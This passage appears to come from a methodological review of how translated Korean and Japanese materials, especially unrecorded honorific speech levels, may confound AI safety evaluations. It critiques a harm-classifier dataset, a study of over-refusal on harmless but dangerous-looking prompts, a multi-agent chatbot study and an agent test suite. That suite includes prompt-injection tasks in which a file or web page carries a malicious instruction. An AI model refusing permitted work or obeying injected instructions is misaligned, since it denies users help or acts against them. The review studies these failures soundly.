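Three raters read each of 50 items per language. They scored the translation from 0 to 100 with a slider, then labelled the English text and its translation as harmful or safe. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| | Korean | Japanese | Reported average, 16 languages |
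|---|---|---|---|
| Translation score | 81.55 | 76.39 | 81.15 |
| Agreement among raters on the English | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Agreement among raters on the translation | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Agreement between majority labels for English and translation | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

(The figures for individual languages put average agreement among raters nearer 0.41 than 0.46, which makes no difference to what follows.)

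The raters could agree poorly with one another and still produce labels that matched almost perfectly because the 0.46 measures agreement between different people reading the same text, while the 0.94 measures agreement between the same group's verdicts on two versions of a text. In an invented example with four requests, each rater gives the English and Korean versions of a request the same label.

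| Request | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority, English | Majority, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a passport | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Pick a lock | harmful | harmful | safe | harmful | harmful |
| Get into a locked phone | harmful | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Close a bank account | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Rater A is strict and rater C is lenient, so they disagree on half of the requests, and alpha among the three raters is only 0.39. But each rater is equally strict in both languages, so the majority labels in the two languages match for every request, and alpha between those labels is 1.

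The 0.94 is therefore reasonable evidence that translation seldom turned a harmful text into a safe one or the reverse. The evidence would be stronger if different people had read the two versions. In *PolyGuard* the same raters labelled both, so a rater who had just marked the English as harmful could repeat the label. The low agreement among raters is a separate problem. It suggests that many items were borderline, or that the raters understood "harmful" differently.

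The result for Japanese was also much weaker than the average. With 50 items, half of them harmful, a single mismatched majority label gives an alpha of 0.96, the figure for Korean. The Japanese alpha of 0.76 corresponds to about six mismatches, so the raters' majority label differed between English and Japanese for roughly one item in eight. Japanese also had the lowest translation score of the 16 languages. A researcher who found an unusual refusal rate in Japanese with these data would have good reason to read the prompts before attributing it to the language.

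Neither kind of agreement measures speech level. If someone rewrote every Korean prompt from *haeyo* to *hae*, the labels should hardly change, because a request for a forged passport would still be harmful and a question about closing an account would still be safe. The translation score could fall if raters disliked the casual endings, but a score of 70 doesn't show whether the problem was a clumsy phrase, a missing detail or an ending that sounded rude.

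The raters may not have been well placed to notice such endings either. Kumar and colleagues accepted people who listed the language as a first, primary or fluent one, so some raters may not have been native speakers. Only ten of the 191 described themselves as Asian, although the languages included Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Ethnicity is a poor guide to which languages someone speaks, so we can't judge a particular rater's Korean from these numbers, but they do make it unsafe to call the exercise a native-speaker review.

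The sample included few harmful benchmark prompts, which matter most to a safety benchmark. The 50 items were balanced between training and benchmark data, harmful and harmless texts, and prompts and answers. An even split on all three would leave about six harmful benchmark prompts in Korean. If one in ten such prompts had a serious error, a random sample of six would contain no serious errors about half the time (0.9⁶ = 0.53).

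### A well-checked Korean translation

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) carried out a fuller set of checks in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (This is not the Yoon behind the generator of Korean banking requests.) They asked whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others. They used harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process, because safety training is likely to interfere with good answers to such prompts. GPT-4o translated 300 of them into Korean and four other languages.

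The researchers gave each prompt to two versions of a model, the released one and a copy with its tendency to refuse removed. GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more helpful. The "Safety Cost" in a language is the rate at which the judge preferred the copy, and the researchers compared it with the rate in English:

extra cost in Korean = Safety Cost in Korean − Safety Cost in English

The extra penalty in Korean was 20.1 points for Gemma 3, 12.2 for Qwen2.5, 3.8 for Llama 3.3 and −13.6 for Qwen3. The researchers attributed Qwen3's negative figure to safety training that often fails to take effect outside English.

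Comparing a released model with another version of it removes some translation problems, because both receive the same Korean prompts and a vague or clumsy one should hurt both. But the comparison cannot remove a problem that affects only the released model. If prompts with casual *hae* endings made the released model refuse more often while the other version answered them all, those endings would raise the Safety Cost.

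Yoon, Park and Ritter therefore also needed to check the translations. CometKiwi-XL, a quality-estimation model, gave the Korean prompts an average of 0.831, the highest of the languages tested, and xCOMET-XL gave them 0.939. The researchers argue that the best and worst languages differ by only 0.06 on CometKiwi-XL, far less than the differences in Safety Cost. That comparison means little because quality scores and preference rates are on different scales. A better argument from their data is that the languages with poorer scores did not have larger gaps.

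| | CometKiwi-XL score | Extra cost, Gemma 3 | Extra cost, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.831 | 20.1 points | 12.2 points |
| Arabic | 0.810 | 19.3 points | 12.9 points |
| Vietnamese | 0.794 | 20.1 points | 11.6 points |
| Thai | 0.791 | 21.1 points | 12.5 points |
| Chinese | 0.771 | 16.1 points | 5.6 points |

Chinese had the lowest translation score and the smallest extra cost in both models. If poor translation were the main cause, Chinese should have had the largest.

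Native speakers of Korean and Chinese also rated 50 prompts per language from 1 to 5. The Korean prompts averaged 4.76 for fidelity to the English and 4.38 for naturalness. Naturalness scores varied more (standard deviation 0.90, compared with 0.56 for fidelity), so some prompts must have sounded noticeably odd. Unsuitable endings are one of many possible reasons, which the ratings do not distinguish.

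Other checks dealt with the judge and the models.

| Possible cause of the Korean gap | Check | Result for Korean |
|---|---|---|
| The judge reads Korean less well than English | translate the answers into English and judge them again | released model preferred 57.1% of the time, compared with 56.0% before |
| The result depends on one judge | use GPT-5.2 on part of the data | gap of 10.5 points, compared with 12.7 for GPT-5-mini |
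| The judge rewards longer answers | compare only answers of similar length | Gemma 3 falls from 20.1 to 13.6 points, Qwen2.5 from 12.2 to 9.0 |
| Removing refusals changed the copy in other ways | use ordinary requests that should not trigger safety training | Gemma 3 falls to 7.9 points, Qwen2.5 to −1.4 |

The first row involves back-translating the models' answers to the Korean prompts, so judging those answers in English could not reveal a fault in the prompts. The last row is indirect evidence about translation, because the ordinary requests were machine-translated too. If translation into Korean favoured the copy in general, the gap should have remained on these requests. It vanished for Qwen2.5, but more than a third of it remained for Gemma 3.

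The researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in whether they had received safety data, which avoided the need to remove refusals afterwards. This experiment excludes Korean because the small models often produced broken Korean text.

No check in the paper covers the speech level of the prompts, and the paper does not test whether changing an ending affects either quality score. The instructions to GPT-4o required an exact match in meaning and a natural result but set no speech level. They also allowed it to adjust "conjugation" for fluency, which in Korean can change the speech level.

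The published refusal rates limit how much this omission could matter. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, the released Gemma 3 refused 16.7% of the Korean prompts and 12.7% of the English ones. Even if the endings caused all the extra refusals, they would explain only about 4 points of the 20.1-point gap. The rest comes from answers that the judge found less useful. Endings could also affect those answers, perhaps by making one version of the model briefer than the other, but less directly than through refusals. The gap for Llama 3.3 is only 3.8 points, so an unrecorded speech level is a much more serious rival explanation for that model.

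### Which speech level a translation system chooses

When the instructions set no speech level, the translation system supplies one, and systems differ in which they tend to use. *Investigating the Automatic Translation of Korean Honorifics* (Cihlar, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of system: sequence-to-sequence models, which are built to turn one text into another; language models trained to follow instructions in general; and language models with further training in translation. Each system translated sentences with and without information about the person addressed.

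The language models trained for translation used polite forms more often than the general ones did, whether or not the addressee was specified, and more often than people preferred. Specifying the addressee made both kinds of language model more casual but sequence-to-sequence models more polite.

Two teams that translate the same English benchmark with different machine translation systems could therefore report different language gaps, as the two teams of human translators did in the earlier invented example. The cause would be harder to notice here, because few readers think of a translation system as defaulting to a particular level of politeness.

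Context can also affect register. A researcher might add a description of the situation only to the difficult prompts, hoping for a better translation. If the pattern that Cihlar and colleagues found holds, a language model would tend to translate those prompts more casually. Speech level would then vary with difficulty, and a higher refusal rate on the difficult prompts could come from their content, their endings or both.

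*PolyGuard* may contain such a mismatch. TowerInstruct, a language model trained for translation, produced the Korean training data, while GPT-4o, a general model, produced the Korean benchmark. If these two follow the pattern, the classifiers learned from more polite Korean than they were tested on. Kumar and colleagues compared translation systems by having GPT-4o grade the results. It rated 1,278 of TowerInstruct's 1,725 Korean prompts entirely correct and 109 bad. But they told GPT-4o to judge only whether each text was a correct translation, not which speech level it used.

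The obvious remedy is to tell the system which level of formality to use. In *Controlling Japanese Honorifics in English-to-Japanese Neural Machine Translation*, Feely, Hasler and de Gispert used rules about verb forms to sort the Japanese sentences in a set of translated pairs into informal, polite and formal. They marked each English sentence with the level of its Japanese counterpart and trained a translation model on the marked pairs. The model could then learn which verb forms go with each mark, since an English sentence alone gives it no basis for choosing between them.

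The researcher can instruct a current language model in ordinary words, such as "use *haeyo* throughout, without *-si-*". The instruction should also describe the speaker and the listener, because a model given only the ending may still use pronouns or vocabulary that do not suit that ending. Someone then has to check every prompt, since a sample of 50 has more than a one-in-three chance of missing an error that affects 2% of the prompts. Using another language model for this check is risky because Jeong and colleagues found that AI judges working alone often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*.

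## Three case studies of results that depend on translated materials

Missing checks matter most when a striking conclusion depends on the unchecked material. Three results from 2026 compare English with Japanese or Korean using translated materials, and none reports the speech level of everything the models read and wrote. This leaves the cause of each difference between languages uncertain, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

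### Safety instructions in Japanese and English

Fukui (2026) reports in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that an instruction to behave safely can make a group of chatbots behave better in English but worse in Japanese. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, calls this "alignment backfire" and compares it to a treatment that harms the patient.

In each run, ten copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, played the residents of a closed facility. Over 15 turns, a script put them under growing pressure, including demands for sexual disclosures and for the expulsion of a resident. Study 1 gave a safety instruction to none, two, five, eight or all ten of the residents, with 15 runs for each number in each language. Fukui scored every run on a group-pathology index:

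index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Each term is the share of remarks of one kind, expressed as standard deviations above or below an average (z). Software treated text in parentheses or asterisks as private thought and used keyword lists to find sexual and protective remarks. Fukui interprets a high score as a sign that members of a group withdraw, tolerate sexual pressure and seldom defend one another.

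According to the methods section, the averages were calculated separately for each condition, which would give every condition a mean of zero. The published results look more consistent with averages calculated within each language. If so, +1 in Japanese and +1 in English are not the same amount of pathology, although the direction of change in each language is still meaningful.

The original language of Study 1's script is unclear. Fukui describes the events as translated for the non-English runs in the methods section, but calls the Japanese script the original in a supplementary table. The pilot study ran only in Japanese, which is consistent with the Japanese script being the original. If so, the English script is the translation. Fukui states that the materials were verified in each language, but does not say how or by whom for Study 1.

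Study 2, which covered 16 languages, has a clearer record of how its materials were translated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the characters, script and keyword lists, and Fukui used back-translation to check the languages with non-Latin writing systems. The translations matched politeness to each society's norms instead of rendering it literally, but Fukui does not report the resulting speech levels. No native speakers reviewed the translations. This limitation is documented for Study 2, and there is no evidence that it also applies to Study 1.

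The table compares runs in which all ten residents had the safety instruction with runs in which none did. Effects are in standard deviations (Hedges' g), and a positive number means more pathology with the instruction.

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Llama 3.3 70B | −1.844 | +0.771 |
| Study 3, Llama 3.3 70B again | −2.72 | +0.53 |
| Study 4, GPT-4o-mini | −1.210 | −0.497 |
| Study 4, Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.617 | −0.144 |

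The improvement in English appears in all three models, though it is not statistically significant for Qwen. The Japanese reversal appears only in Llama, as Fukui acknowledges, and even there the evidence is modest. The 95% confidence interval in Study 1 runs from 0.06 to 1.92, and Fukui had not predicted the reversal. (The abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, but the methods section says Study 1 was not.) Study 3's effect of +0.53 is in the same direction, but with 15 runs per condition its standard error is about 0.37, so it is compatible with no effect.

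Study 2 adds less support than it seems to. Its main table lists a change of +0.77 for Japanese and −2.49 for English, but the condition averages in the same table imply +0.21 and −1.03. The +0.77 matches the Japanese effect size in Study 1 and the −2.49 matches the English difference in means, so both may have been copied by mistake. The listed and implied changes have the same sign in every language. Fukui used the signs to sort the languages into two groups, eight where the index rose and eight where it fell, so the groups are completely separated by construction. In the group where the index rose, the overall trend was close to zero and not statistically significant.

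A follow-up, *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026), varied the wording of the ethical instructions and added Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports a full replication of an earlier Japanese result for Llama, but on a different index, "dissociation", which adds protective speech and subtracts sexual content. The paper does not replicate the reversal in group pathology. The Llama runs came from existing data, and none of the other three models showed the pattern.

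Fukui attributes the original reversal to Japanese directing protective speech towards group harmony. About 89% of protective remarks in Japanese appealed to the group, compared with 41% in English, and Fukui argues that "let's all support each other" does little for the person under attack. The Japanese share was the same with and without the safety instruction, so Fukui has to argue that the instruction amplified an existing tendency.

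Another possible cause is the language of the safety instruction, which was English even when the conversation was in Japanese. Fukui raises this problem and notes that resolving it would require testing a Japanese instruction in a Japanese conversation, which the experiments did not do.

Register could also affect the keyword counts. One such error occurred in Study 4, where GPT-4o-mini often wrote *minasan* ("everyone"). The software counted the honorific *-san*, which usually follows a name, as a reference to an individual. Fukui's correction raised the model's measured ratio of group words to individual references from 1.4 to 1,555. The pathology index does not include this ratio, but it relies on the same kind of word matching.

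The example keywords for sorting protective remarks into types suggest a similar problem. *Yurusarenai* ("unacceptable") becomes *yurusaremasen* in polite speech, and *kimochi wa wakaru* ("I understand how you feel") becomes *kimochi wa wakarimasu*. A search for the plain forms would miss the polite ones. The examples for group harmony, such as *minna de* ("all together") and *kyouryoku* ("cooperation"), stay the same at every speech level, so polite speech could make group harmony's share of the remarks look too high. The full keyword lists may include the polite forms.

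The safety instruction might change the speech level, since it tells residents to decline "respectfully" and to treat everyone with equal respect. Suppose residents make 100 protective remarks both with and without the instruction, and 60 of them are polite with it but 20 without it. If the list misses half of the polite remarks, the software counts 70 protective remarks with the instruction and 90 without it. The index rises even though the residents are equally protective.

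In the main text, Fukui reports 1.63 times as much protective speech in Japanese with the instruction as without it. But the supplement lists 263.7 keyword matches with the instruction and 258.2 without, a ratio of 1.02. The smaller ratio could mean that the instruction hardly made Llama more protective in Japanese, or that the keyword list missed some of the change.

Fukui has published the conversations, so the smallest useful test needs no new runs. Japanese speakers who don't know which residents had the instruction could label a sample of remarks as protective or not, and as polite or plain. If the software misses many more protective remarks when the instruction is present, and correcting the counts removes the reversal, then register caused the reversal. If it misses similar shares in both conditions, the test would not rule out Fukui's explanation.

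To test whether the speech level of the Japanese script affects how residents behave, Fukui would need to run the script in both plain and polite Japanese, each with and without the safety instruction. Relabelling would not show this. If the whole 0.77 effect occurred at only one speech level, about 50 runs in each of the four conditions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two levels.

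### Price negotiations in Korean and English

*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) tested whether an instruction such as "be headstrong" has the same effect on bargaining in two languages, and concluded that it often does not. Two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash played buyer and seller for 12 American classified advertisements, including cars, phones and housing. The buyer was cooperative, neutral or headstrong, and the seller either was told it needed cash urgently or was not. Each combination was run three times in each language, for a total of 432 negotiations, two of which were unusable.

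Gemini also translated the advertisements and instructions into Korean. One of the researchers, a fluent Korean speaker, compared every line with the English, but nobody else reviewed the translations and there was no back-translation. The reviewer found and removed friendly lines that Gemini had added to the end of four advertisements, such as an invitation to message the seller.

Eom and Khandwekar never name the speech level, but their published instructions all use *hapsyo* statements without *-si-*, an ordinary style for written instructions, such as 현금이 필요합니다 (*hyeongeumi piryohamnida*, "need cash"). The advertisements were all in one polite style until the reviewer rewrote four of them with the clipped noun endings common in Korean listings, so the Korean condition deliberately mixes registers. Eom and Khandwekar do not report the speech level the buyers and sellers used with each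 other, which matters most for a claim about politeness.

The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, including a repeat of the experiment with a second model, Qwen3.7 Flash.

| Buyer | Gemini, English | Gemini, Korean | Qwen, English | Qwen, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% | 48.6% | 63.9% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% | 33.3% | 45.8% |
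| All | 52.5% | 77.3% | 34.7% | 48.6% |

Gemini's agreement rate was 24.8 percentage points higher in Korean, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.7 to 34.7 points. Buyers opened with similar offers in both languages, but sellers then conceded more in Korean. Qwen's difference was 13.9 points, with an interval of 0.0 to 28.7. The agents spoke English in 12 of Qwen's Korean runs, but excluding those runs did not change the estimate. Eom and Khandwekar reasonably call Qwen's result directional support and not a replication.

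The two models' results are less alike when broken down by the buyer's personality. Gemini's gain in Korean comes entirely from neutral and headstrong buyers, partly because cooperative ones had almost no room to improve. Qwen's gain is similar for all three personalities. The evidence that Korean produced more deals is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed how particular personalities behave.

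To study politeness, Eom and Khandwekar had Qwen label each turn of Gemini's negotiations. Qwen identified acts that threatened the other side's face, such as rejecting an offer, and used Brown and Levinson's categories to classify any softening. Sellers softened 11.7% of these acts in Korean and 3.6% in English, while buyers softened 51.6% in Korean and 44.9% in English. The researchers checked the labels only informally.

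These labels probably don't measure honorifics. A Korean seller speaking politely would put a respectful ending on nearly every sentence, so if Qwen had treated those endings as softening, the rate should have been far higher than 11.7%. Either Qwen mostly ignored the endings or the sellers were not using them. The softening could also come from the bargaining, since a seller who is about to lower the price has less reason to be blunt. The abstract says the politeness analysis "reveals why" the languages differ, but the main text says the labels do not establish a cause.

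Eom and Khandwekar's main explanation is that a model acts differently on the same social instruction when the language changes. They accept that a translated instruction might be stronger or weaker than the English one, but their data limit how much this could explain. Neither the buyer nor the seller received any extra instruction when the buyer was neutral and the seller had no urgent need for cash. In that condition, 50.0% of the Korean negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 11.1% of the English ones, and a mistranslated personality cannot account for this 38.9-point gap.

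Other wording in the prompts could have affected the results. Every negotiator received a sentence giving the item, its listing price and a private target price. The Korean instruction calls the listing price 정가 (*jeongga*), which usually means a shop's regular, undiscounted price. A model might haggle differently over a shop price than over a private seller's asking price. The target also mattered, because English buyers often treated it as a firm limit and walked away. Among neutral buyers facing sellers who were not in a hurry, this ended 28 of the 36 English negotiations, while Korean buyers walked away from 13 of 36.

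A register effect would mean respectful Korean makes the agents more accommodating. The researchers propose separating the language of the instructions from the language of the conversation, and pairing a Korean-speaking agent with an English-speaking one. These experiments would help locate the language effect, but the Korean could still use a single, unrecorded speech level.

The smallest test of register would use only the neutral buyer and the unhurried seller, where the gap is large and there are no personality instructions to translate. Each of the 12 advertisements would have three negotiations entirely in *hapsyo* and three entirely in *hae*, for 72 in total. Running both versions again is safer than reusing the old results, because the researchers did not record the exact version of Gemini. A Korean speaker would also need to confirm that the agents kept to the assigned speech level.

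If the share of deals fell from about 50% in *hapsyo* towards 11% in *hae*, register would explain much of the gap. Some of the fall might come from agents treating *hae* as rude between strangers, which is also a register effect. If the share stayed near 50%, the respectful endings would be an unlikely cause, and something else about the language or the translation would have to explain the gap.

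### An international test of AI agents

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Government institutes from several countries, all members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran the tests mainly to improve testing methods. The Korean contribution also reports lower scores in Korean than in English and concludes that the models need more safety training in Korean.

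Two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in English and in each of eight other languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In 93 of them, the user openly asked for something harmful. Another 38 were harmless requests in which a file or web page contained a malicious instruction, and the remaining 25 were harmless requests that the agent could handle dangerously. The pass rate combines several kinds of behaviour, because refusing a harmful request counts as a pass, while refusing a harmless one counts as a fail, as do some technical failures.

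Most of the tasks came from public English benchmarks. The researchers turned some questions into orders, for example changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". The national institutes translated the tasks, mostly starting from machine translation, and native speakers validated the translations. The institutes also machine-translated the system prompts.

The Korean contribution does not identify the translators or give the number of human judges or the speech level. The only clue about register is that the models reportedly adjusted their "honorific and informal tones" to the wording of the prompt, which suggests that the Korean prompts did not all use the same register. The Telugu contribution reports that one person corrected the output of Google Translate and judged the agents' work, and a second person reviewed both.

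Two of the printed averages for the Korean pass rates appear beside the wrong categories, so the table gives averages recalculated from the individual figures.

| Korean pass rate | Fraud | Sensitive information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 34.25% | 44.78% | 39.51% |
| Model B | 22.41% | 18.37% | 20.39% |
| Average of the two models | 28.33% | 31.58% | 29.95% |

The Korean section gives 39.51% as the average pass rate for fraud and 20.39% for sensitive information, but these are the averages for Model A and Model B. The misprint makes fraud tasks appear to pass about twice as often as sensitive-information tasks, when they actually passed slightly less often.

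The English pass rates in the Korean section are 59.53% for Model A and 23.98% for Model B. The first conflicts with the main text, where Model A's highest pass rate in any language is about 57%. Model A's gap between English and Korean is therefore 20 points by the Korean section's figures, but at most about 17.5 by the main text's.

Results for identical tasks in the two languages make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap.

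| | Pass in Korean | Fail in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in English | 62 | 50 |
| Fail in English | 9 | 118 |

If language made no difference, the 59 mismatched results should split about evenly, but 50 of them favour English. Each model attempted each task only once per language, so some results would probably change on a second attempt, but random changes should not favour one language so strongly.

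Stricter judges could explain the gap between the English and Korean results. Singapore produced the main English annotations, which Korea, Australia and Japan then validated, while each institute judged its own language. The Korean section does not say whether the same people judged both versions of a task. In the Japanese contribution, members of the Japanese institute judged both English and Japanese and found a much smaller gap. Weighting the Japanese contribution's figures by the number of tasks of each type gives the stronger model a pass rate of about 56% in English and 52% in Japanese.

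Technical problems may also lower the Korean scores. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. Seah and colleagues list such mismatches as a limitation of the whole exercise. The Korean contribution recommends reporting refusals separately, which would make the scores easier to interpret.

It also notes that agents tended to start work immediately in Korean but more often asked a clarifying question in English. Weaker safety training or the form of the request could cause this. For example, an agent might take a blunt *hae* command as an order to start immediately, but check the details first when asked politely. The results do not show whether this happened.

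An earlier exercise by the same network tested models in conversation instead of as agents and found pass rates of up to about 99%. Its results do not help explain the Korean gap because the two exercises used different models and tasks. The later exercise improved on its methods by comparing annotators with two AI judges instead of one and giving annotators a sheet without the judges' labels.

The smallest test of register would be to give Model A the 93 openly harmful tasks in Korean twice, once in *hae* and once in *haeyo*, with the same tools and judges. Because every task is harmful, a pass is always a refusal. The judges should see only the agents' actions and a neutral description of each task, so that the prompt's wording does not influence them. The same judges should also review Singapore's English annotations.

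If the agents' refusal rate were close to the English rate at one speech level and much lower at the other, register would explain most of the gap. If it were below the English rate at both levels, the Korean institute's explanation would be more plausible. With 93 tasks, the test should detect a difference of around 20 points between the speech levels but could easily miss a five-point difference.

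## Human raters of honorifics: selection, training and reliability

The retests proposed for the three case studies would all need someone to confirm that each text is at the speech level the experimenter assigned. Reporting that native speakers reviewed the prompts is not enough, because a native speaker may check meaning well but identify verb endings poorly, or identify the endings correctly but misjudge how they sound to other people.

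### Meaning, form and effect

Raters can answer three different questions about the Korean request 계좌 만드는 법 알려 주세요 (*gyejwa mandeuneun beop allyeo juseyo*, "please tell me how to open a bank account").

| Task | Question | Suitable rater |
|---|---|---|
| Check the meaning | Does the Korean ask for the same thing as the English? | someone fluent in both languages |
| Identify the form | Which speech level is it, and does it contain *-si-*? | a native speaker trained to name the forms |
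| Judge the effect | How respectful and natural would it sound from a customer to an unfamiliar bank clerk? | a broad panel of ordinary native speakers |

The question about the form of 주세요 has a correct answer, *haeyo* with *-si-*. Raters need training to answer it because the suffix has merged with the ending, so a Korean speaker can use 주세요 correctly every day without knowing that it contains *-si-*. The question about effect concerns how readers react, so the evidence has to come from people like the ones the prompts are meant to represent.

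*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) used different people to label linguistic forms and to judge their effect. The source texts were five English emails from an employee to a supervisor: a request, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a message of thanks. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese three times, using a different prompt each time. One prompt contained only the translation request, another described the Japanese supervisor who would read the email, and the last added guidance on Japanese business etiquette. A trained native speaker labelled the forms in the 15 translations. A separate panel of 50 native speakers then rated whether each email's politeness, directness and formality were appropriate.

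| | Translation only | Reader described | Etiquette guidance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Panel's average rating (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |

The bare prompt kept the American first names and added *-san* or *-sama*, although Japanese business etiquette calls for a surname and a job title. (The five first names in the last column come from full-name signatures.) The two more detailed prompts changed the forms of address conspicuously but raised the panel's average by only 0.2 to 0.3 points over the bare prompt. Both increases were significant, but the difference between the two detailed prompts could be chance. Researchers need the labels to identify what changed and the ratings to measure the effect, which they might have greatly overestimated from the labels alone.

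### What ordinary speakers mean by "polite"

Korean raters need questions written in Korean, which has several words for "polite". Soung-U Kim and Lucien Brown interviewed 20 Korean speakers about such words for a chapter in the volume edited by Mary Shin Kim. They counted how many speakers said each kind of behaviour was owed to elders and superiors, and how many said it was owed to anyone.

| Term | Approximate meaning | Owed to superiors | Owed to anyone | Both |
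|---|---|---|---|---|
| 예의 바르다 (*yeui bareuda*) | to have correct manners | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 존중하다 (*jonjunghada*) | to be respectful | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| 친절하다 (*chinjeolhada*) | to be courteous | 1 | 19 | 0 |

The choice of word could therefore change the result of a survey. Suppose a school principal makes a request of a young teacher in *hae*. A rater who thinks of 예의 as something juniors owe to seniors may find the request acceptable in terms of 예의 but lacking in 존중. Asking about 친절 would measure something different, because the people interviewed associated it with strangers and shop assistants, and some considered it insincere. Researchers should publish the Korean wording of the question. It may also help to avoid these words by describing the situation and asking whether the bank clerk would take offence.

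Kim and Brown point out that earlier accounts of these concepts relied almost entirely on scholars' own intuitions. Hwang (1990), for example, separates deference, shown through honorifics, from politeness, shown through softening. He considers 아버님, 이것 치우십시오 (*abeonim, igeot chiusipsio*, "Father, put this away") deferential but impolite, because it uses honorifics in a blunt command. He considers 인수야, 이것 좀 치워 줄래? (*Insu-ya, igeot jom chiwo jullae?*, "Insu, will you put this away for me?") polite but not deferential.

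This distinction is useful for designing prompts, but ordinary speakers may not make it. Kim and Brown found no evidence for it beyond linguists' invented examples, and scholars' terms for the two concepts, 공손 (*gongson*) and 존대 (*jondae*), are rare in conversation. If a panel is asked how polite a request is, it may judge the softening and the honorifics together. Showing the panel prompts that differ only in the ending avoids this problem.

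Fourteen of the 20 people also mentioned 태도 (*taedo*), an attitude that shows in posture, facial expression and voice. One student said that honorific endings spoken while sprawled on a sofa would not count as honorific speech. A written prompt doesn't convey posture or voice, so raters have to imagine them and may imagine different ones. Telling raters who is writing, to whom and why should reduce this variation.

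The interviews record how people talk about politeness, which may differ from how they would rate a prompt. Everyone interviewed worked or studied at the same university in Seoul.

### The case for training, and its limits

Training gives raters shared labels. Without it, one person may call 알려 주세요 "formal", another "polite" and a third "normal", and a researcher cannot tell whether they disagree about the sentence or just use different words. Training also teaches raters to check every ending, which helps them notice register mixing. A prompt might open with 계좌를 만들고 싶어요 (*gyejwareul mandeulgo sipeoyo*, "I want to open an account", *haeyo*) and end with 방법 알려 줘 (*bangbeop allyeo jwo*, "tell me how", *hae*). Someone reading for content could easily miss the switch.

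Even long training does not guarantee agreement. For *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students label sentences from 22 English TED talks. The students decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed an emotion, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing. They spent a semester learning these categories, with homework and practice in pairs. Two students labelled each talk, and a senior researcher labelled a sample of 440 sentences as a reference.

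| Average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Among students | Students and senior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence evaluative? | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Emotion | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Judgement of behaviour | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Assessment of a thing | 0.20 | 0.25 |

These figures are low, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so they do not show whether the training helped. The students were also not native speakers of English, and Imamovic and colleagues blame some of the disagreement on language skills and tiredness. Evaluative language is also harder to judge than verb endings. Native Korean speakers should agree much more often about whether a sentence ends in *-yo*, though perhaps not about whether a sudden shift to *hae* is playful or careless.

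Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, and raters of honorifics could have the same problem. In one long sentence, a speaker said that biologists were "furious" with him and that there was "absolutely" no evidence of life beyond Earth. One student labelled "furious" and the other labelled "absolutely", so they disagreed because they had judged different words. Raters who must give a whole Korean prompt one speech level could likewise judge different parts of a prompt that begins in *haeyo* and ends in *hae*. Imamovic and colleagues recommend having annotators mark the expression that led to each label. For honorifics, that means labelling every sentence ending separately.

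The main objection to trained raters is that they may impose textbook norms. A rater who has learned that adults address strangers in *haeyo* might mark a young person's deliberate alternation between *haeyo* and *hae* as an error. Kim and Brown's interviews suggest that experts can misjudge ordinary speakers in this way. Earlier accounts emphasised respect for elders, but 17 of the 20 interviewees described 존중 (respect) as something owed to everyone. The Korean concept of face, which scholars had treated as the motive for politeness, came up only once, in passing.

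This objection applies mainly when trained raters judge a text's effect, and much less when they only record its form. If one rater records that the last sentence is in *hae*, a second trained rater can check it. Whether the *hae* is a mistake depends on the speech level the experimenter assigned, and the panel should judge whether it sounds rude.

### Age, region, gender and the translator

Age may affect how people judge respect. In Kim and Brown's interviews, five of the nine students who defined 무시하다 (*musihada*, "to be disrespectful") described it in terms of hierarchy, but only one of the ten professors did. The groups are small, and the students, who averaged 21, were near the bottom of the university hierarchy, while the professors, who averaged 51, were near the top. Kim and Brown attribute the contrast to both age and position. A panel of only students, who are often the easiest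 people to recruit, could still misrepresent how the general public hears a *hae* request.

The interviews provide little evidence about region, because only two of the 20 people reported speaking a regional dialect. Region could affect how raters classify a form as well as how they perceive its effect. For example, a rater from Seoul may be unsure how to classify 오이소 (*oiso*, "please come"), a polite command in the Gyeongsang dialect of the south-east.

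An unbalanced panel can also distort an average. Tenzer and colleagues' panel had 41 women and nine men. Suppose women in such a panel rated one version of an email 0.4 points above another, and men rated it only 0.1 points above. The average difference would be about 0.35 points, compared with 0.25 for equal numbers of women and men. Reporting each group's results separately would reveal the imbalance, although nine men are too few for a precise estimate.

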